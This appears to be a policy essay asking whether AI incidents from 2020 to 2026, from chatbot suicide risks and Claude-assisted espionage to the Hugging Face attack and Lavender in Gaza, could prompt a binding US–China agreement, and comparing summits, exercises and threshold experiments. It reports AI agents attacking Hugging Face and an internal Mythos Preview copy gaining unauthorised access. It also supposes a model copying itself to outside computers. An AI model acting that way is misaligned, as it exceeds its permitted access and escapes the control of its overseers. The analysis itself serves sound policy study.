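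OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With some 800 million users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The figure does not show how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped. It is also a statistic rather than an event, and each country can address this kind of harm with its own consumer law.

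### Espionage, Mythos Preview and biological weapons

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation.

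This case crossed borders and involved China and the United States, the two countries whose consent to an agreement matters most. But the public heard of the campaign only two months after Anthropic detected it in September. Some security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for outsiders to check. Governments spy on one another all the time, and an American official could conclude that China was the problem and that the United States needed better AI for defence. The people behind the campaign also chose its targets, whereas Toner describes the Hugging Face attack as the first that AI conceived, designed and carried out.

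The next alarm came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted it to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave them access so that they could secure their software. Booth reports that an internal copy had gained unauthorised access, which Anthropic discovered when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

Mythos Preview was a surprise and a warning, but it had no victims, and its importance was debatable. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear improvement in finding them. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public, with safeguards, which made it harder to argue that this level of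 ability was too dangerous to sell.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on biological weapons described a more frightening kind of misuse. According to Martin, users in unnamed countries had tried to get Claude's help with research that could contribute to such weapons. An engineered disease could easily harm every major power, so this danger has more potential to unite rivals than the others. But nobody released a pathogen, outsiders could not judge how close the users had come, and experts disagreed about how alarmed to be. Because Anthropic did not name the countries, the public also had no government to hold responsible.

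### The autumn cyberattacks and the November outages

Attacks by people using AI agents increased sharply in autumn 2026. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold.

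The attacks did real harm in many countries at once, so on cross-border harm they are a stronger candidate than the Hugging Face incident. They are weaker in almost every other respect. No single attack stood out, the victims had little in common, and investigators often suspected that AI was involved but could not confirm it. The British agency said that the attacks used existing methods, made faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This suggests a need for better domestic security more than for a treaty.

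A series of failures a few weeks later looked much more like a focusing event. Between 11 and 17 November, technical failures hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) described how the failures drew attention to AI. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

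The connection to AI was indirect. Organisations were rushing to fix the many software flaws AI had found, and rushed fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such a fix. But a rushed fix, unlike an AI system attacking an airport, gives governments little reason to limit AI.

In November people suspected AI, but the available evidence pointed to ordinary faults. This was the reverse of Elmore's invented hospital disaster. Officials who have dismissed one false alarm may be slower to believe the next, which could make a real attack harder to recognise.

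### Military uses of AI

AI may have contributed to more deaths in war than in any other area, but its role there is also the hardest to establish. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel mentioned the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, and said that such weapons could be programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say whether a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone. This may have been the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon, and the public heard about it more than a year later.

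In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants, and said the system was only a database that helped analysts compare sources.

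Lavender is the only candidate here that might have reached Herger's threshold for deaths. But the number of people it listed is not a death toll, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those killed would have lived if human analysts had chosen the targets. The deaths were also spread over months of a war that killed many others. Most people who were horrified blamed Israel's decisions, while Israel's supporters blamed Hamas.

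These cases had an advantage over the incidents at AI companies because governments could already discuss autonomous weapons at the CCW talks in Geneva. But Lavender recommended targets to people, so a ban on weapons that attack without human control might not have covered it.

### How the candidates compare

The Hugging Face incident comes closest to Birkland's definition, but it lacked the deaths and the serious cross-border harm that might have given other governments a direct stake. In every candidate incident that involved deaths, people could plausibly blame a person, a war or an illness instead of the AI system.

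| Event | Sudden and rare | Worst known harm | Public and officials learned together | AI's role clear | Harm across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya drone attacks, 2020 | Yes | Unknown | No | No | Unclear |
| ChatGPT's release, 2022 | Yes | None at release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lavender in Gaza, reported 2024 | No | Deaths, number unknown | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Deaths linked to chatbots, from 2024 | No | Deaths | No | Disputed | Little |
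| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Partly | Stolen data | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Unauthorised access | Partly | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Stolen credentials and data | Nearly | Yes | Little |
| Bioweapons report, September 2026 | Partly | None known | No | Partly | None known |
| Cyberattacks, autumn 2026 | No | Many data breaches | No | Partly | Yes |
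| Outages, November 2026 | Yes | Grounded flights, lost services | Yes | No evidence of an AI cause | Little |

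## What governments did after the incidents of 2026

Between July and early December 2026, AI companies and governments made eight notable appeals and agreements on the risks of AI, but none created a legal duty for any state.

| Date | Who | What they asked for or agreed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,171 employees of AI companies | International work on tools to slow AI development | Request |
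| 12 September | Leaders of four AI companies | A slower pace; two also promised access for outside evaluators | Company promises |
| 23 September | UN Security Council | Debate on international safeguards | No agreement |
| 25 September | United States and China | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Political commitment |
| 29 September | White House and AI companies | Safety commitments, with audits to follow | Voluntary |
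| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing and shared alerts | Voluntary |
| 19 November | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions | Spoken understanding |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General | A global framework within a year | Request |

### The companies' appeals

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees of AI companies, warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the whole industry deliberately. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

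The organisers dated the statement only to July, so it is unclear whether it came before or after 21 July, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The order is less important because the statement is about automated research and does not mention the attack. One signatory, Dawn Song of Meta, commented that AI agents could now find and exploit real software flaws, but she based this on her own tests.

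Amodei went further on 12 September, in an essay that called for slower development and warned that rogue agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk had signed an open letter calling for a pause in 2023, but he had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown.

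The most concrete promise was about outside evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic would give them offices, access badges and company laptops to monitor its safety practices, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company can withdraw such a promise at any time. The four leaders also had not agreed on what "slow" meant.

Amodei described three kinds of international agreement, from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Or they could limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. By early December the United States and China had not announced even the easiest of these, although the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop biological weapons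 by any means.

Amodei also acknowledged that companies in democracies could not slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers without falling behind. If the lead were six months (an invented figure) and American companies halved their speed while Chinese ones did not slow down, the lead would disappear after a year, and the Americans would have gained only six months of extra time. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so on these numbers his plan would need China's cooperation.

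Neither government welcomed the idea. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quoted President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson complained of "fearmongering" in response to an essay in which Amodei called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they wanted favourable regulation or were trying to influence the elections.

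### The Security Council session

France convened the Security Council on 23 September to discuss AI. Amodei told its members that AI could endanger all of humanity, and Altman said that people could lose control of the future to it. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI at the centre of the G20's work when Britain chairs the group in 2027. He wanted a single set of global safety standards.

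The United States opposed this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new system of global governance. He had told the same Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected centralised international control of AI, so the American position was much the same before and after the incidents of 2026. The United States could also have vetoed any binding resolution.

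Pakistan raised a different concern, warning that countries must not use safety as a reason to deny others technology. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, interpreted this as a criticism of American limits on chip exports. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, so the incidents cannot have inspired it.

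Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, told the Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards had blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead. He concluded that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself, a view few supporters of tighter rules would share.

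### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most important agreement involved only the United States and China. A few days before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the US Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail.

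Late on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which differ little except in what they call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up their work on military crisis communications, but the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

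The two governments wanted different outcomes from the dialogue. Kratsios wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main forum, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported.

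China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during the trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Whether the dialogue has met depends on whether this counts as a meeting. It was the first under the two countries' trade consultations, but American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

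The next exchange was due in November. On 8 October a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when it would take place, and she referred him to the responsible department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. The talks had not yet taken place on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government is known to have since confirmed that the exchange took place or that the channel works.

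The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the US and China to share methods of testing models and to warn each other directly about serious incidents. But neither government has said publicly which incidents would require a warning, who would staff the channel for sending it, or what would happen afterwards.

Some people in China see these gaps too. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two countries first needed to agree on what counts as a major risk, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do if one side failed to report. The last point would go well beyond anything American officials have described.

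A channel between governments also depends on what companies tell them. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack 12 days after the main attack began, and California's reporting law did not require it to tell anyone. If a similar attack had hit a Chinese company, American officials might have learned of it from the Chinese government. The channel would be much more useful if both countries required their companies to report such incidents promptly.

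Like the 1963 hotline, the AI channel costs little and requires neither side to give up any weapons. But the hotline agreement specified the cables and equipment, while the AI channel still has no public definition of an incident.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The White House also promised minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by 31 January 2027.

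These deadlines make the accord more specific than most international texts on AI, but it is only between one government and companies that government can already regulate. It could still help a later international agreement, because auditors already working inside a company could check whether the company complies with it.

France's Paris Call of 9 November involves more countries but is less specific. Six governments, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as Stanciuc reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

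### Shenzhen and Guterres's appeal

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described their public positions as opposed, since Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

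The two parts of Bessent's description differ widely in scope. A rule for all military decisions could restrict a small drone that picks its own target, while a rule for major operations might restrict only the order to attack, after which thousands of such drones could choose their own targets. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

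Xi and President Biden had already reached a similar understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that commitment. The Shenzhen understanding seems broader but is less well documented. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States may be willing to promise China human control in general terms, but not to accept a treaty that defines what human control requires.

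The two powers also kept competing. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers could rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. People who blame attacks on a rival's technology can easily conclude that their own country should build faster, as many Americans did after Sputnik.

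On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot require any country to take part. The Geneva conference had ended two days earlier without deciding whether its own instrument would be binding.

### What the incidents caused

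The Hugging Face attack alone did not prompt the company leaders' appeals. Amodei's essay came 53 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility and 17 days after METR and Redwood Research published their much more alarming account. Only days before the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and told the BBC that there was a strong chance everyone could die in the immediate future if AI companies did not slow down. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, gave a similar warning. ABC News and TechRadar both present the leaders' appeals as a response to Coxon's resignation.

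Martin considered Amodei's essay the most immediate cause of the public attention, but saw it as part of a broader shift in opinion that the incidents and earlier warnings had begun. This is plausible, but an expert's judgement three days after the essay is not strong evidence about how much each cause contributed.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and publicly warned about AI. Later that month, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. None of them promised to slow down, so researchers' warnings alone were not enough to produce such promises. The incidents may explain the difference in 2026, but by then the models had also become far more capable, and companies expected them to automate research.

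The companies also had political reasons to endorse safety. Congressional elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and some legislators were pushing to stay in session to act on AI. Berkowitz thought that endorsing safety might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The companies could still have been sincere, since Altman also said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to sell shares to the public in 2026, and such a delay can be expensive.

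Much of the diplomacy after July would have taken place anyway, because leaders already had occasions to discuss AI. World leaders gather at the UN every September, and the Security Council had held its first meeting on AI in July 2023. Trump had said in October 2025 that Xi would visit the United States. The Shenzhen meeting, held at an annual summit, was Trump and Xi's third of the year, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

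The incident channel is the measure most likely to have resulted from the incidents, because its purpose matches what happened. Yuyuan Tantian argued that both countries would need to know at once if a model escaped or went out of control, which is close to what happened in the Hugging Face attack. But no record of the private talks shows that Bessent or He had the attack in mind. American officials proposed alerts for threats to national security, which could equally include a cyberattack by criminals.

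AI-assisted killing in Ukraine seems to have had less influence on these steps. In August a Russian drone that apparently used AI chose a target by itself and killed three Ukrainians, according to Kentaro Toyama, a University of Michigan professor quoted by Borenstein and Peltz. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned the General Assembly that AI might soon decide what happened on the battlefield. But the company leaders were mainly alarmed about general-purpose models, even though the July attack by those models had hurt nobody.

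### What the public thought

By autumn 2026, Americans had been worried about AI for years. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC found that 64% of American adults held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

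Three years earlier, in July 2023, a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, had found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The questions and the people polled were different, so the figures are not evidence that concern fell, but they show that a large majority could favor slower development long before the incidents of 2026.

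The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they feel more concerned or more excited about AI. The share who felt more concerned than excited rose after the release of ChatGPT, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. The polls from autumn 2026 cannot measure the effect of the July attack in the same way, because that would require a pollster to have asked an identical question shortly before and shortly after it.

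Politicians may also respond to how strongly people feel, which these percentages do not measure. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still vote based on food prices. Congress's sudden interest in AI before the elections suggests that legislators thought the issue had become more important to voters, but they could have been wrong.

### Two readings of the response

On one reading, a policy window opened but produced only voluntary commitments, so a shock was not enough to bring about a binding agreement. Yuyuan Tantian also wrote that the "policy window" had opened, and that both China and the United States were willing to cooperate. The problem had reached the agenda, but the two governments had no agreed treaty text, and the United States still objected to global rules. It repeated that objection at the Security Council, when it announced the dialogue with China, and again in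 Shenzhen.

The other reading is that the response was large for such a small shock. The July attack did little known damage, yet within 66 days of OpenAI's admission, the leaders of four rival companies had called for a slower pace and the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel. On this reading, a disaster with thousands of victims might lead to a treaty.

This second reading overstates the effect of the incidents by attributing almost everything that followed to them. Coxon's warning, the elections and the schedule of summits explain part of the response. The reading also depends on governments accepting stricter rules as the harm grows, which the responses to SARS and COVID-19 give reason to doubt.

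No incident in 2026 came near Herger's threshold, and the United States and China avoided binding limits, as the missing-catastrophe view predicts. The record therefore cannot show that a real catastrophe would fail to produce such limits. But the United States discussed the danger at the highest level and still refused binding limits. A defender of the view can reply that leaders who discuss a danger are not necessarily afraid of it.

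Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they published a definition of an AI incident and a deadline for reporting one, each country could at least tell whether the other was keeping its promise, though the channel would still not bind either of them.

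## What kind of AI incident could lead to a binding agreement?

No AI incident up to December 2026 came near Herger's threshold, so predictions about the effects of a worse one have to rely on general criteria, crisis exercises and laboratory experiments. All three suggest that the type of incident matters at least as much as the death toll.

### Eight criteria

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists what an incident would need to bring about effective action:

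1. Likely: the incident could plausibly happen.
2. Timely: it comes early enough for governments to prevent something worse.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
4. Sudden: people experience it as a single moment, before they can get used to it.
5. Unexpected: it falls well outside what people thought plausible, so they can't dismiss it as bad luck.
6. Attributed: people believe that AI caused it.
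7. Backlash: it turns people against further AI development.
8. Response available: a suitable policy already exists and has well-placed advocates.

Several of these criteria resemble Birkland's definition or the five conditions drawn from past warning shots. The most useful addition is backlash, which helps explain why Hiroshima and Sputnik led to more weapons. The essay leaves the last criterion out of its analysis because that criterion depends little on the incident.

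According to the essay, AI need not have caused the incident, as long as people blame AI for it. Blame may be enough for public anger, but the claim is less convincing for a treaty, because negotiations take years and a government that wanted to block the treaty could point to any evidence that the blame was mistaken.

The essay applies the criteria to three kinds of incident. An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, just as scientists still disagree about where the 1918 influenza began. An AI company's records could help, but the company might not have kept them or might want to hide them. Doctors would also be using AI to fight the disease, which would weaken any backlash against AI.

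Military uses of AI are less likely to lead to a binding agreement. The US military's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to speed up targeting, has an estimated 80,000 users. Image recognition made targeting ten times faster, and language models then made it another five times faster. Officers see these benefits, but so much is secret that the public sees little. In Ukraine, ground robots carried out nearly 24,500 missions in the first quarter of 2026 without causing worldwide alarm. The Ukrainian General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, which gives other armies a reason to want them.

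Attacks on infrastructure can provoke strong emotional reactions. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. The attack damaged no equipment but caused panic buying and queues for petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little impression abroad. According to the essay, attackers are likely to use AI in any future case, but most people would probably respond by wanting AI for defence.

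The paper concludes that quite possibly no warning shot will produce an adequate response, so governments should act now. It sets a demanding standard for an adequate response, which is a halt to the development of more capable general AI. An incident that fell far short of prompting a halt could still lead to a treaty on sharing warnings. Treaties in other fields also haven't required all of the criteria to be met. Governments agreed to cut CFCs even though the ozone hole had been growing for years.

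### Where the criteria conflict

The most serious conflict is between the need for a visceral incident and the need for a timely one. A more harmful incident would be more persuasive, but an AI system that could cause enormous harm by itself might already be too capable to stop. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. The harm might stay small and then suddenly become total.

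Misuse of a much weaker system could cause great harm early enough, but it would teach governments little about keeping control of AI itself.

An incident also becomes less surprising as it becomes more likely. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and the next one will surprise fewer people, whether or not AI played a part. Campaigners who describe a disaster often enough for the public to recognise it also make it less surprising.

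Suppose an incident, once it happens, has a 70% chance of meeting each of the six criteria from timely to backlash. If those chances are independent, it has a 12% chance of meeting all six (0.7⁶). Ten such incidents would give a 71% chance that at least one met them all, which is a reason for optimism about repeated warnings. In reality, the chances would fall as people got used to the incidents.

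### Four scenarios

The table gives a rough judgement of what four hypothetical incidents might lead to. Each result applies only if governments agree on something binding, which they might not.

| Incident | Who would be blamed | Would rivals share the loss? | What is ready | Likeliest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week-long power failure in several countries | Probably a hostile state at first | Only if it hit both sides | US–China incident channel; a voluntary UN rule | Duty to notify |
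| AI-assisted biological attack | The attackers, then perhaps an AI company | Yes | Biological Weapons Convention; Security Council powers | Safety standard |
| Unintended fighting between nuclear powers | The other side | Yes | Statements on human control; older rules for encounters at sea | Narrow prohibition |
| Loss of control, contained in time | The developer | No | US–China incident channel | Duty to notify |

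#### A week without power

Suppose the electricity fails in several countries for a week and hundreds of people die. Governments would first have to decide whether they were under attack, and by whom.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how Americans might react to an AI incident. The research organisation RAND ran an exercise four times with a total of 50 participants, including current and former senior officials, who played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had disrupted power, water and other systems and left 26 people dead in Los Angeles. The players learned only in the second half that AI agents had carried out the attack without human control.

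The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had caused the incident, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had caused it, they wanted a coalition that included China. If AI agents were acting alone, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, so blaming the wrong party in the first week could ruin the chance of an agreement.

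The exercise had no Chinese team, so it cannot show what China would have accepted. Attribution would matter there too. A blackout that hit only one side's allies would also give the other side little reason to make concessions.

If investigators did blame uncontrolled AI, the easiest agreement to reach would be one requiring countries to warn each other, as they agreed to do after Chernobyl. The US–China channel could be a starting point. A ban on attacking power grids is less likely. In 2015, UN experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, but the rule is voluntary, and the NotPetya cyberattack came two years later.

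#### A biological attack

Both the United States and China would suffer from an engineered disease. Hass and Chan note in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* that before the Beijing summit of May 2026, American officials named threats from non-state actors as a possible area of cooperation.

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes an exercise at that year's Munich Security Conference. Fourteen senior figures and experts, some from Chinese institutions, considered a fictional pandemic that extremists had caused with the help of AI and that killed 60 million people. Nobody favoured waiting to see how the risk developed, and the participants thought the Biological Weapons Convention and WHO lacked the expertise to deal with it.

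Even so, they had little interest in creating entirely new international regimes. They most favoured "managed access", which would require people to show a legitimate purpose before using the most powerful biological AI tools. This is a safety standard that would let most research continue.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from ten RAND exercises with 119 participants. The participants' highest priority was better monitoring and early warning of disease. One of the main questions they had to settle was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on dangerous groups.

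These exercises are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a real disaster, because simulated deaths do not anger voters. But the participants were the kind of people governments would consult, and they did not ask for a ban on powerful AI.

Governments can quickly create binding duties against a common enemy. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council unanimously ordered all countries to make financing terrorism a crime and freeze terrorists' money. In 2004 it ordered them to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. Neither order needed ratification. After a biological attack, the Council could similarly require every country to control access to dangerous AI tools, leaving the details to national law.

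This makes a biological attack the most likely of the four to lead to a binding agreement, but only if the attackers clearly belonged to neither the American nor the Chinese side. If the United States suspected a Chinese laboratory, or China suspected an American one, either country could veto a resolution.

#### Fighting that nobody intended

A confrontation at sea could lead to a binding agreement if AI systems on both sides misread the other side's movements and hundreds of sailors died before the two presidents stopped the fighting. Each government would probably blame the other and refuse to share records that revealed how its weapons worked. But both would have lost people, and both leaders would have been personally involved, as Kennedy and Khrushchev were in the Cuban missile crisis.

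The United States and the Soviet Union regulated this kind of danger during the Cold War. After a series of close encounters, including collisions between their warships in 1967, they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It required ships to keep clear of each other and banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's vessels. It did not limit how many ships either navy could build.

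A similar agreement on AI might require a country to warn its rival about malfunctions and forbid AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. The ban is plausible because Xi and Biden had already affirmed human control over that decision, so their countries would give up little. Compliance would be hard to verify because satellite images can't show whether a person or a program gave an order. A wider ban on AI in military command would be less likely because it would threaten systems that armies find useful, such as Maven, and less likely still if one side's AI had helped it win the battle.

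#### A loss of control that nobody notices in time to fear

Suppose a company discovers that a model has copied itself to outside computers and shuts down every copy within two days. Investigators would know whom to blame, and nobody would be hurt. This incident would provide more evidence than the other three about whether people can keep control of AI, but it would put the least pressure on governments.

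Gwern writes, in a comment quoted by readers under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, that what one person sees as a warning shot, another sees as a minor bug that is easily patched. *The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a further problem, named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. People who are easily alarmed raise each concern about AI too early, and others rightly dismiss it. The concern is then harder to raise again after the technology has improved.

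The most likely result is a duty to report similar escapes, perhaps through the US–China channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support alone "produces a channel rather than a process". Governments also need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. Rival governments would have more at stake if the copies had reached computers in both countries.

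A ban on building systems above a certain level of ability would be much harder to agree on, because governments would have to decide where the dangerous level begins, and none of these four incidents would show that.

### An experiment on uncertain thresholds

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem for climate change in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They asked whether people would cooperate to avoid a disaster if they did not know how much restraint was enough.

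Ten players each had €11 to spend and another €20 at risk. Each could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 apiece and ten more at €1 apiece for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05, but if the total fell below a threshold, every player lost €15. The players could propose a target and make nonbinding pledges.

Most groups cooperated when the players knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they did not. Not knowing exactly how much money the disaster would cost them made little difference.

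Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how uncertain the threshold was. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report the results in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Ten groups played each version. The middle column, which is calculated from the rules of the game, shows the average value of one more chip to its buyer once the group was within the uncertain range.

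| Threshold, in chips | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was 150, the group could avoid disaster if each player bought 15 chips for €6. A player who held back one €1 chip would cause the disaster and lose far more. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip cut the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. For €1, the buyer gained €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 payment. The chip was worth €2 to the group, but the buyer lost €0.80, so everyone was tempted to leave it to somebody else.

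The temptation disappears once a chip is worth more than €1 to its buyer, which happens when the uncertain range is narrower than about 16 chips. This fits the results. Slightly better information about the threshold may therefore not change what people do, while a precise estimate can.

Hurlstone and colleagues used a different game to test whether a warning halfway through could help groups that started out uncertain about the threshold for avoiding disaster. The 240 players, in groups of six, made contributions over ten rounds, and the expected threshold was $120. If that had been the actual threshold, 90% of groups that knew it would have avoided disaster, compared with 30% of groups told it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. The figure was 40% with a warning that narrowed the range to $84–156, and 70% with one that narrowed it to $108–132. Each version had only ten groups, so even the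 rise from 30% to 70% could have been chance, although the narrower warning did clearly increase contributions.

### Danger without a location

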